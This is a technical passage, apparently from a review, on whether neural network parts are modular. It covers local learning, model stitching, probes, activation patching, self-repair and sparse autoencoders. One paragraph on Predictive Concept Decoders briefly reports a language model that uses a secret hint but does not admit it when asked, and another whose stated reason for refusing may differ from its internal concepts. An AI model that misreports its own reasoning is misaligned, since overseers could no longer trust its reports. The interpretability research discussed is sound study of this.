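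Toth and Oprisa do use an ordinary loss, but their gap of 0.04 nats is per byte, while Moon and colleagues' gap of 0.062 nats is per token. If a token covers about four bytes of English, 0.04 per byte is about 0.16 per token, which is the larger gap. As a share of the total loss, the two gaps are about 3% and 2.6%. The blocks in BlockTrain are also not completely independent, because they all help to train one shared table of byte representations. Toth and Oprisa do not claim that the gap would stay small in larger models.

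### The remaining gap

Local learning changes the training method, so its results are evidence only about whether a network needs training coupling. A useful network clearly doesn't need all of it, since a language model trained in two blocks comes within about 1% of the end-to-end loss. But local learning has not fully matched end-to-end training in any like-for-like test on next-token prediction.

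These results fit the design view best. The performance gap between local and end-to-end training grew with the number of boundaries, shrank with larger blocks and depended heavily on the local loss. In Moon and colleagues' larger model with four blocks, a better head and a better objective together removed 45% of the original gap. The remaining 55% could still support the service view, as could the fact that layer-wise classifiers benefit so little from depth. These experiments did not support the entanglement view's prediction that large systems would learn more reliably in separate parts, though few of them used systems large enough to test it.

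It remains unclear whether the rest of the gap comes from missing feedback or from local losses that are not yet well designed. A larger version of Moon and colleagues' experiment could settle much of this by training models of perhaps 400 million, 2 billion and 10 billion weights, with several seeds at each size. One series would keep the number of blocks fixed and another the number of layers per block, to separate the effect of scale from that of deeper blocks. The end-to-end models would get the same amount of computation as the local ones, including the computation used by the heads, and all models would be evaluated by likelihood on the same held-out data.

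Such an experiment should also include a network with all the auxiliary heads but no stop-gradients. Moon and colleagues' end-to-end baseline has no auxiliary heads, so their gap combines the effects of blocking gradients and of training early layers to predict the answer. If the network with heads and gradients did as badly as the locally trained one, the extra losses would explain the gap. If it matched ordinary end-to-end training, while local training still did worse at every size even with the best local losses available, that would be strong evidence that early layers need gradients from later ones.

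## Do trained parts fit only each other?

Swapping parts directly between two separately trained networks usually fails, but it often works if a linear map converts one network's representation into the other's. Researchers disagree about what this shows, because such a map can succeed even when the two representations have little in common.

### The same content in a different basis

Take a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity, so that $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

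$$W_2W_1x = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x.$$

The network on the right has the representation $Ah$ instead of $h = W_1x$, and its readout undoes $A$. This is a *change of basis*. Both networks compute the same output for every input, so any loss on the output is the same for both. Weight decay narrows the choice of $A$ but still allows any rotation, because rotating a weight matrix doesn't change its overall size.

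Suppose a steering network has two hidden values and a readout that subtracts the second from the first, $W_2 = (1, -1)$. A second network differs from it by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2A^{-1} = (1, -2).$$

For an image that the first network represents as $(3, 1)$, the second has $(4, 1)$. These are the outputs for each combination of representation and readout:

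| | First readout | Second readout |
|---|---|---|
| First representation | 2 | 1 |
| Second representation | 3 | 2 |

Each network gives 2 with its own readout, but swapping the readouts makes both answers wrong. The two representations contain the same information, since multiplying by $A$ or $A^{-1}$ turns one into the other.

Most networks have a nonlinearity between the matrices, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This removes most of the freedom. If the values before the ReLU are $(1, -2)$, applying the ReLU and then $A$ gives $(1, 0)$, but applying $A$ first gives $(-1, -2)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$. The only changes that pass through a ReLU layer for every input are reordering the units and multiplying a unit's value by a positive number that the next layer divides out. That still leaves many equivalent networks, since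 even ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

A raw swap can therefore fail even when the two networks are identical apart from the order of their units, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. This is technically fit coupling, but it comes from the random starting weights, not from a deeper dependence between the parts. Bansal and colleagues also mention earlier work on networks that share their starting weights and the early part of training. The loss can stay low all along a straight line between the final weights of two such networks, which suggests that they still use the same basis.

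The staged car doesn't have this problem because its 13 intermediate numbers have fixed meanings and units. For networks trained only on a final loss, it is more useful to ask how well their parts fit after correcting for differences in basis.

### New upper layers on old lower layers

One way to remove the basis problem is to train new upper layers on top of the old lower ones, since the new layers can learn to use whatever basis they receive. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) did this with an eight-layer convolutional network that had been trained to sort about 645,000 ImageNet photographs into 500 classes and had reached 62.5% accuracy. The network's first $n$ layers were copied and frozen, and all the later layers were given new random weights and trained on the same photographs and task.

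The new network did as well as the original with one or two frozen layers. It did worse with three to six, especially with four and five. Accuracy was nearly back to the original level with six frozen layers and stayed there with seven. When the copied layers could also learn, the drop disappeared at every depth.

This experiment tests co-adaptation because the task stays the same, so the drop in performance can't come from features being too specific to a different task. The frozen layers also contained the necessary information, since the original upper layers reached 62.5% using the same features. Good upper layers therefore existed, but gradient descent didn't find them again when the lower layers were frozen. The team attributed the recovery near the output to having only one or two layers left to relearn.

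They also froze layers trained on one set of 500 classes and trained the remaining layers on the other 500. Accuracy fell again, and they separated two causes by comparing this drop with the same-task results. Broken co-adaptation caused most of the drop at layers three to five, while features specific to the old task caused most of it at layers six and seven. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by a total of about 8 percentage points when the classes were split at random and 25 when they were split into man-made and natural things.

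These results are good evidence of fit coupling in the middle of one network. They also count against the idea that joint training always produces it, because there was no sign of it when the network was split after the first or second layer. But the team trained the new upper layers from scratch and never tried upper layers from another network, so performance may have dropped more because the new layers were hard to train than because the lower layers needed the original ones. The network was also an early design, without BatchNorm or shortcuts around layers.

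### Training features for many classifiers

Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, tried to prevent co-adaptation by never letting the features train with the same classifier for long. With $F_\phi$ for the layers that compute the features and $C_\theta$ for a classifier on top, they look for

$$\phi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta_\phi}\, L\big(C_\theta(F_\phi(x)),\, y\big),$$

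where $\Theta_\phi$ is a collection of weak classifiers for the current features. In practice, each training step goes as follows:

1. Give a new classifier random weights and train it briefly on a small batch of images. For CIFAR-10, this meant 100 images and 32 updates.
2. Update the feature layers to reduce this classifier's error on another batch.
3. Throw the classifier away.

The classifiers have to be weak because a strong one could draw a complicated boundary between the classes, and the features would then adapt to that boundary.

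To test the result, Sato and colleagues froze the features and trained a new classifier on them. They did the same with four jointly trained networks: an ordinary one, one with random noise added to the classifier's weights, one with BatchNorm, and one with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In all four, a new classifier trained on all 50,000 images did worse than the original classifier, a sign of some co-adaptation even close to the output. With fewer images, the methods differed enormously:

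| How the features were trained | Images used for the new classifier | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak classifiers | 10 | 14.45% |
| Jointly, with BatchNorm | 100 | 16.93% |
| Jointly, with noisy weights | 1,000 | 14.75% |
| Jointly, ordinary | 10,000 | 14.50% |
| Jointly, with dropout | 50,000 | 14.95% |

A single image per class was enough because the features of each class had shrunk nearly to a point, much as in neural collapse. One image therefore locates its class's point, and any classifier that separates the points will work. Sato and colleagues prove that the features become exact points under strict conditions, including two classes, a linear classifier and batches of one example per class. On CIFAR-100, where the features were less tightly clustered, one image per class gave an error of 46.03%, still lower than any other method achieved with the full data.

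This method makes the readout replaceable by never training the features and the final classifier together, so the network is not trained end to end. It also does not test how well the feature layers fit each other.

### Stitching two networks together

Stitching uses upper layers that have already been trained, but in a different network. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. Let $f_{\le \ell}$ be the first $\ell$ layers of one network and $g_{>\ell}$ the layers after $\ell$ in another. A small map $s$ joins them, and training adjusts only $s$. The *stitching penalty* is the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of $g$ on its own:

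$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s \in S} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>\ell} \circ s \circ f_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate, a penalty of 3% means $g$ misclassifies three more images in every hundred with the borrowed layers than with its own. A penalty of zero means the borrowed layers are as good as its own, and a negative penalty means they are better.

The set $S$ of allowed maps has to be simple, or $s$ could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues used linear maps. In a convolutional network, their map applies the same matrix at every position in the image, so it can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. It can undo any reordering or rescaling of the units. In the two-value steering example, $s = A^{-1}$ converts the second representation into the first, so the penalty is zero.

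Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and stitched them at many depths. The penalty was never more than about 3% across the networks tested, which included several residual networks, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, they joined lower layers trained without labels to a network trained end to end on the labels, and the penalty was at most about 5%. Even lower layers trained only to tell animals from objects could replace the first half of a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

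A network trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when its lower layers were replaced with layers trained on 25,000. Layers from a wider network also improved accuracy. Bansal and colleagues see "a certain kind of modularity" in this, because better layers can go into an existing network without retraining the rest. As a control, they stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers, so the map alone does not explain the success of trained layers.

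These results are hard to reconcile with the entanglement view's prediction that substitutes will fail badly. They also suggest another way to read the 2014 experiment, in which new upper layers trained from scratch did worse than the originals. In the later experiment, upper layers from a different network came close after a linear conversion. Joint training may therefore find upper layers that are hard to find any other way but that suit the lower layers of many networks. But the two experiments used different architectures, so comparing them cannot establish this.

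### Stitching in noise and distant layers

The main objection is that stitching can succeed with parts that have almost nothing in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also joined models trained on unrelated tasks and other kinds of data to networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet. Stitching worked even with random noise, provided the noise was clustered.

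Noise could work if each cluster corresponds to a class. Suppose every image of a 3 produces roughly the same random vector, every image of a 7 produces another, and so on. A linear map can send ten linearly independent vectors to any ten targets, so it can send each cluster to a point that the upper layers label correctly. The stitched network could then be perfectly accurate even though the lower part supplies only the label. Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as a control, but this can't reveal the problem because an untrained network's activations don't form such clusters.

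This most weakens the evidence from late layers, where a trained classifier groups its inputs by class anyway. A low penalty at the very first layers also means little, because a map can sometimes undo the effect of even a few random layers. Stitching is probably most informative in the middle layers.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a similar problem by joining layers at different depths. They trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, all with over 90% accuracy, and stitched every block of each network to every block of every other. A layer stitched well into almost any position at the same proportional depth or earlier in the receiving network, although they had expected it to match only one or two layers at about the same depth. For example, a layer three quarters of the way up one network could supply the input to a layer a quarter of the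 way up another.

One explanation is that a late layer still encodes the class, and the map only has to pass it on. Another is that the map finds unusual activations that happen to produce the right answer, which Hernandez and colleagues call "hacking". To test this, they compared the map's output with the activations that the receiving layer normally gets. The difference was usually larger than when they trained the map to reproduce those activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

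Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, made a stronger case for hacking. They compared the usual method, *task loss matching*, which trains the map to give correct labels, with *direct matching*, which ignores the labels and makes the borrowed activations resemble the originals:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert s(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \big\rVert.$$

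They trained ten residual networks with eight blocks each and ten small vision transformers with twelve. For every layer, they asked which layer of the same network, or of another network with the same design, gave the most accurate stitch. A sensible measure should pick the layer itself in the same network and the corresponding layer in another. These are the shares of layers for which it did:

| Comparison | Residual network | Vision transformer |
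|---|---|---|
| Same network, task loss | 63.75% | 24.17% |
| Same network, direct | 100% | 100% |
| Different networks, task loss | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Different networks, direct | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task loss matching, a transformer layer's best match within its own network was usually a different layer. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize activations that a layer would not normally produce. Task loss matching produced such activations in most cases, and the detector could often separate them completely from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when the map joined a layer to itself and training had started from a map that changed nothing.

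Task loss matching is therefore much better at showing that two parts don't fit than at showing that they are alike. If even the best map fails, the parts are incompatible in that basis-free sense. Success still has some practical value, because the stitched network classifies the test images correctly. But a receiving layer that gets activations unlike any from its training may behave unpredictably on other inputs, which usually matter to an engineer replacing a part.

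### Inputs that one network treats as identical

Suppose one network recognizes lemons by colour and another by shape. On ordinary photographs, both cues give the same answer, so a network stitched together from the two can do well on every test image. The difference between the original networks appears only when the cues disagree, as with a yellow car.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, turn this into a test. They start with random noise and adjust it until the lower layers $f_{\le i}$ represent it almost exactly as they represent a chosen training image. If $f$ uses only colour and the chosen image shows a lemon, the result may have the lemon's colours but no recognizable shape. They then train the map on these artificial images, using the receiving network's response to them as the target. Finally, they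 measure how often the stitched network agrees with the receiving network on real test images.

If both networks ignore the same things, the receiving network $g$ responds to the artificial image as it does to the original, and the map learns the usual conversion. If $g$ relies on shape, it responds differently to the artificial image. The map then learns to convert a lemon's representation into the wrong response, so the stitched network fails on real lemons. The method needs $g$'s responses as targets because the artificial image keeps the original's label, so training on the correct labels would hide the difference.

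The team tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, each with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The network had learned to use the pixel and did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. With standard stitching, its deep layers still appeared highly similar to those of a normal network. Under the new test, the similarity soon fell to chance.

Ordinary networks also proved less similar under the new test. Agreement fell more steeply with depth when a network was stitched to one trained from another random start than when it was stitched to itself, and more steeply still when the other network had learned its features without labels. So separately trained networks probably fit each other less well than the penalties of a few per cent suggest. The closest match was between networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to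 cause mistakes. This supports the design view, because the choice of training data affected how well the parts fitted.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of similarity for checking any of these methods, and that they tested only image classifiers. Their artificial images may also be unlike anything a camera would produce. Two networks might respond differently to such images and still be good substitutes for each other in ordinary use.

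### Do representations converge across models?

Some researchers think parts from different models will fit together more easily as models improve. According to Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Huh and colleagues observed in 2024 that the representations of deep networks tend to align as the networks get larger and more capable. Huh and colleagues conjectured that these representations are approaching a shared, accurate description of reality, an idea called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

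One common way to measure such alignment is to compare how two networks relate the same examples to each other. For each network, one fills a matrix $K$ with the inner products between the representations of every pair of examples, which are large when two examples have similar representations. The *kernel alignment* of two networks is

$$\frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K_1, K_1\rangle\,\langle K_2, K_2\rangle}},$$

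where $\langle K_1, K_2\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that the matrices are proportional.

Rotating a representation doesn't change its inner products, so rotations don't affect this measure, but other changes of basis can. If one network represents two examples as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another represents them as $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the networks' alignment is $5/\sqrt{34}$, or about 0.86, even though the next layer could undo the doubling by halving one weight.

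Insulla and colleagues prove that kernel alignment limits how much loss stitching can add, provided that a small change in the upper layers' input can cause only a limited change in their output. High alignment therefore makes a good stitch more likely, but the stitches with clustered noise show that a stitch can work well without it.

Different measures of similarity also give different results on real networks. Bansal and colleagues compared stitching with a version of kernel alignment that first subtracts each feature's average. For networks that differed only in their random initialization, alignment varied widely and was sometimes close to zero, while the stitching penalty stayed small. Between lower layers trained with and without labels on CIFAR-10, alignment ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, while the penalty never exceeded 3%. One reason is that alignment depends on every strong direction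 in a representation, including those the later layers ignore. For example, appending a thousand random numbers to a representation would reduce its alignment without making it less useful.

*Neural Thermodynamics* predicts that representations converge only up to a change of basis, so even complete convergence of this kind would not let models swap parts without converting between their bases. Alignment is also measured on a particular set of inputs, so two highly aligned models could still rely on different cues that happen to agree on those inputs.

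### Skipping and repeating transformer layers

Within a single transformer, layers may be easier to rearrange because they all read from and add to the same running vector, called the *residual stream*. Where an ordinary layer replaces its input, a transformer layer adds a correction to it:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + f_i(h_{i-1}).$$

In an ordinary network, each layer can represent its output in its own basis, as long as the next layer undoes the change. In a transformer, $h_{i-1}$ passes unchanged into $h_i$, so a change of basis has to apply to the whole residual stream at once, with every layer adjusted to match. Two layers of the same transformer therefore share a basis, while layers from transformers with different random starts generally don't.

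The addition also limits the damage from reordering layers, at least when the corrections are small. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, and two layers add $0.1h$ and $0.1h^2$. In the normal order, the stream becomes 1.1 and then 1.221. In the reverse order, it ends at 1.21, a difference of less than 1%. Leaving out either layer gives 1.1, about 10% too low. If the layers replaced their input instead of adding to it, the normal order would give 0.001 and the reverse order 0.01, ten times as large.

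For small corrections, the effect of reversing two layers is approximately

$$J_2 f_1(h) - J_1 f_2(h),$$

where $J_i$ is the rate at which layer $i$'s correction changes with its input. It is small if neither layer's correction does much to alter the other's. Nothing in end-to-end training guarantees this. One layer could write a value into the stream that the next layer needs, and reversing those two would break the computation.

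Balogh and Jelasity's comparisons within one network also test what happens when layers are skipped or repeated. Joining the third layer's output to the input of the eighth skips the layers in between, while joining a late layer to an early position runs some layers twice. In their small vision transformers, most such networks classified almost as accurately as the original after the map connecting the joined layers was trained on the task. By that measure, a transformer can skip or repeat several layers without much harm.

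But the trained map may account for much of the result. Under direct matching, accuracy was low whenever the map failed to produce normal activations, and every layer's best match was itself. The layers therefore have distinct functions, even if the network can tolerate losing some of them. Reordering the layers with no map and no retraining is a cleaner test of the residual stream's effect, because no further training can hide the damage. Even so, good accuracy after removing a layer wouldn't prove that the layer was a separable module, because later layers may compensate for its absence.

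### What a replaceable part would have to do

The failure of raw swaps is nearly structural, because any loss on the output alone is the same for networks that differ only in the order of their units. But it is the least troublesome kind of fit coupling, since a shared starting point, a loss on the intermediate layer or a linear map may remove it. The coupling that remains after such a correction varies with depth, architecture and training, as the design view predicts. It was undetectable after the first two layers of the 2014 network, clear in the middle layers, and fairly small in Bansal and colleagues' image classifiers when measured on familiar images.

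Even so, the parts are not modules in the strict sense. Stitching replaces everything below a cut, while an engineer usually wants to replace one part and keep what lies on both sides of it. Each new pair of networks also needs its own fitted map. And matching one network's activations to another's provides no specification of what either part is supposed to compute.

A better test would cut several networks trained from different random starts into three parts each and exchange only the middle ones. Each exchange needs a map on either side of the borrowed part, fitted by direct matching without labels. The test should cover ordinary data, data from a different source, and inputs for which the borrowed part gives identical outputs. For comparison, it should also try each network's own middle part, reinserted with the same kind of maps, as well as an untrained part and clustered noise.

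If the borrowed parts did as well as the network's own refitted part on all three kinds of data, while the untrained part and the noise failed, that would be a counterexample to the claim that fit coupling is structural, apart from the choice of basis. If borrowed parts kept doing worse in every architecture, including large language models, and better maps didn't help, co-adaptation would be the likelier explanation.

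## Does the representation show what the output depends on?

A representation shows what information the later layers receive, but not which parts of it they use. To find that out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. The outputs alone reveal even less, because two networks can produce the same outputs through very different internal computations.

### Information the readout ignores

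Suppose the last hidden layer of a steering network has two units. The first, $h_1$, is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. The readout is

$$\hat{s} = -0.5\,h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

A linear probe fitted to tell wet roads from dry ones can use $h_2$ alone and classify every image correctly. But wetness has no effect on the steering, because the readout multiplies $h_2$ by zero.

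Training may take a very long time to remove the unused unit. The Canonical Representation Hypothesis predicts that directions with no effect on the loss disappear from a representation, but this relies on weight decay. As long as the readout does not use $h_2$, the gradient for the weights that produce it is zero, so only weight decay changes them, multiplying each weight by $1 - \alpha\lambda$ at every step. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the weights are still at 37% of their original size after a million steps. Even then the probe would do just as well, since a larger probe weight can make up for the smaller activation.

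A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose two units each take the value 1 or $-1$, and the output depends on whether their signs match. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, but a readout with a hidden layer can get all four.

### Controls for probes

Probing became popular among researchers who wanted to know whether networks trained to predict words had learned grammar. Some worried early on that a probe, because it is also a trained model, might learn the grammar on its own and rely little on the representation.

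Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorizing labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A representation can't contain labels made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. On the word representations they tested, commonly used probes with hidden layers had low selectivity, while linear probes had higher selectivity.

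This control makes it more likely that the information comes from the representation, but it doesn't test whether the network uses that information. For example, the wet-road probe would easily pass it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can recover a property that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense never varied and so couldn't help. Probes could still recover the property from the trained networks. Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with, which suggests that training left unused information in place. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that appeared in the data as random noise.

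In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned the question round and removed a property to see whether the network's behaviour changed. Their method fits a linear probe with weights $w$ and subtracts the part of the representation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w.$$

It repeats this with new probes until none does better than chance, then passes the altered representation to the rest of the network. In the steering example, removing wetness sets $h_2$ to zero and doesn't change the steering, while removing the distance from the lane centre makes the car go straight wherever it is in the lane.

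They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Removing part-of-speech information damaged its predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about where phrases start and end did almost no damage, although a probe could recover that information. Across the properties they tested, probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on a property.

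Removal leaves in place any information that a linear probe can't detect, so a network may go on using the property in another form. It can also remove too much. If a network represents wet roads and low speed along similar directions, subtracting one will weaken the other, and an analyst may attribute an effect of speed to wetness.

### Changing activations and allowing for repair

*Activation patching* is a more flexible test. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an activation, then runs the network on a second input, replacing the same activation with the saved value. If the output moves toward the answer for the first input, the output depends on that activation. Unlike a probe, this test includes the computation in the later layers.

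But the later layers may also compensate for the change. Suppose one component normally adds 2 to the score of the correct answer, and a later component adds to the score only when the first adds less than 2, to make up the difference. If a researcher removes the first component, the later one adds 2 and the score stays the same, so the first appears useless. If the researcher also holds the later component at its usual value of 0, the score falls by 2, which shows that the first component had supplied the entire score.

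McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights and called it the Hydra effect. When they removed one attention layer, which lets a token draw on information from other tokens, a later layer partly compensated. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which might encourage a network to develop such backups.

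Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied considerably between inputs. Some of it came from the final normalization step, which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

A simplified example shows how normalization can do this. Let the first number in the final representation $(3, 4)$ be the score for the correct answer. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, normalizes the score to 0.6. If a head supplied 1 of the 3, removing it leaves $(2, 4)$, whose length is 4.47, and the normalized score falls to 0.447. With the old length it would have fallen to 0.4, so rescaling alone offsets about 24% of the drop, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

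A change in the output is therefore much stronger evidence than no change. The regulator in the earlier example wants steering within a lane not to depend on the vehicle in front, and so has to rely on the weaker kind of evidence. Engineers would have to show that no path through the network carries the vehicle's influence on steering, including paths that become active only when the engineers block another path.

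### Concepts in driving models and language models

NVIDIA's engineers explained their steering network by highlighting the parts of an image that affected it most. This shows where the important information is, but not how the network represents it. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, look for named concepts inside newer end-to-end driving models, which predict several possible paths for the car and score each on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

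Their main tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a representation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$x \approx Dz.$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the representation, and $z$ gives how strongly each feature is active. There are more features than entries in $x$, but only a few may be active at once. The driving model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains. The researchers name a feature by looking at the driving scenes in which it is most active or most influential.

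So far this only shows what information is present. To find out what the scores depend on, they first estimate the effect of resetting each feature to its average value $\bar{z}_i$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i),$$

where $f$ is one of the scores. They then take the features with the largest estimates, actually reset them one at a time, and measure the change. The first step is fast but can go badly wrong. If a score rises with a feature up to 1 and then stays flat, $f = \min(1, z)$, a feature with value 3 and average 0 has an estimated effect of zero. Resetting it would lower the score by 1. A feature that is usually in the flat region might therefore never reach the second step.

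Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features linked to mistakes made the network better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is good evidence that the scores depend on those features. It is weaker evidence that the features are named correctly, since one called "red light" might respond to something that usually accompanies a red light. They suppress the features in the representation just before the scores, where little computation remains that could compensate for the change. That makes the test cleaner, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the features.

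The features might also depend on the autoencoder. A small one may find a single broad feature that a larger one splits into several narrow ones, which makes it hard to regard either version as the network's own. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that language models' representations are sums of basic features and derives the surprising prediction that broad features lost to splitting should come back in even larger autoencoders. Tests on real models found cases of this. The result makes it more plausible that some features belong to the network, but it doesn't show whether later layers use them.

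Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an interpreter to predict a language model's behaviour. An encoder reads activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reduces them to 16 active concepts per token, out of 32,768. The decoder, a second language model, receives only these concepts and a question, such as whether the first model assumes the user is a woman. They report that the system can detect when a model has used a secret hint but doesn't report using it when asked.

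In one example, a model refuses a harmful request and says it is protecting the user, while the decoder attributes the refusal to legal liability. Concepts connected with liability were active, but this doesn't show that they caused the refusal. The encoder and decoder were first trained to predict the next words of ordinary web text. This training favors extracting anything in the activations that helps with prediction, whether or not the first model uses it. The decoder is also a modified copy of the same model, and its output can include inferences of its own. Suppressing the liability concepts and checking whether the model still refuses would be a more direct test.

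### One image from two networks

All these methods are meant to identify what a given network uses. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a network's outputs reveal whether its internal organization is good. It compares pairs of networks that generate the same image.

One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The software then mutated and combined the networks behind those images to make the next 15, sometimes adding new units and connections. Users could publish an image for others to continue breeding. Nobody set a target, and one picture might turn into something quite different over many generations.

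Each Picbreeder network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running every pixel through the network gives an image of each hidden unit's activations as well as the output, which makes the network unusually easy to inspect. The units use various functions, including sines and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position gives the same value at matching points on the left and right, so one unit can make everything downstream of it symmetric.

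The team converted three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, into ordinary layered networks that compute the same functions. They then trained networks with the same architectures from new random weights, using gradient descent to match the images on all 65,536 pixels at each of 100,000 steps. The resulting skull looked the same as the original.

In the evolved skull, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate hidden units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

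The team also ran *weight sweeps*, in which they varied one weight while holding the others fixed and redrew the image each time. In the evolved skull, one weight opened the mouth and another closed an eye. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull produced only distortions. In the trained apple, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

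Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each concept and separate mechanisms for independent concepts. They hypothesize that networks trained toward a fixed objective tend to become fractured and entangled.

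The function $|x|$ gives a simple example of fracture. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to contrast networks that capture its symmetry with networks that don't. With $R$ for the ReLU, here are two ways to compute it:

$$\text{unified: } k\,[R(x) + R(-x)], \qquad \text{fractured: } a\,R(x) + b\,R(-x).$$

When $k$, $a$ and $b$ are all 1, the outputs agree for every $x$. Raising $k$ to 1.5 changes the outputs at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ from 2 to 3. Raising $a$ to 1.5 changes the output at $x = 2$ but not at $x = -2$. The difference appears only when somebody alters the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the hypothesis the same way: two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under intervention.

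### How much the skull proves

The trained copy is unlikely to be just as orderly in another basis. The team redrew its activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and found them slightly more organized but still far less so than the evolved network's. They also changed whole columns of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. This produced meaningful variations only in the evolved network, though random directions could miss a basis in which only a few directions are meaningful. Networks that used only ReLU units showed the same disorder.

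Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and the images as a toy domain, and they don't claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. They also don't blame gradient descent alone. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced networks with more units and connections than the originals when it had a fixed Picbreeder image as its target. Kumar and colleagues think the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm, and that other architectures or additions to the loss might help. They chose which sweeps to print in the paper, though they published all of them.

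The way Picbreeder works suggests another explanation. After each round of breeding, users chose the next parents from the mutated versions, so a line of images continued only if people liked some of its mutants. Over many generations, this indirectly favoured networks whose mutations produced attractive images. A weight sweep tests nearly the same property. The trained copies had to match one image, and their loss did not reward good variations. Both versions fit the same architecture, so the comparison is strong evidence that a loss on the output does not determine the internal organization. It is weaker evidence about what gradient descent does when its data contain many variations.

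The difference can still matter in practice. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds of network on only part of their inputs, then tested them on the rest. The unified networks forgot substantially less, provided the new pattern fit their existing organization.

### When gradient descent gives orderly internals

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether architecture could reduce the disorder. They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomized its weights and retrained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many hidden units became symmetric. They also developed a method for shrinking a dense trained network, which finds pairs of units in the same layer with very similar activations, removes one from each pair and retrains the rest. Repeating these steps reduced one network from 5,477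 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns.

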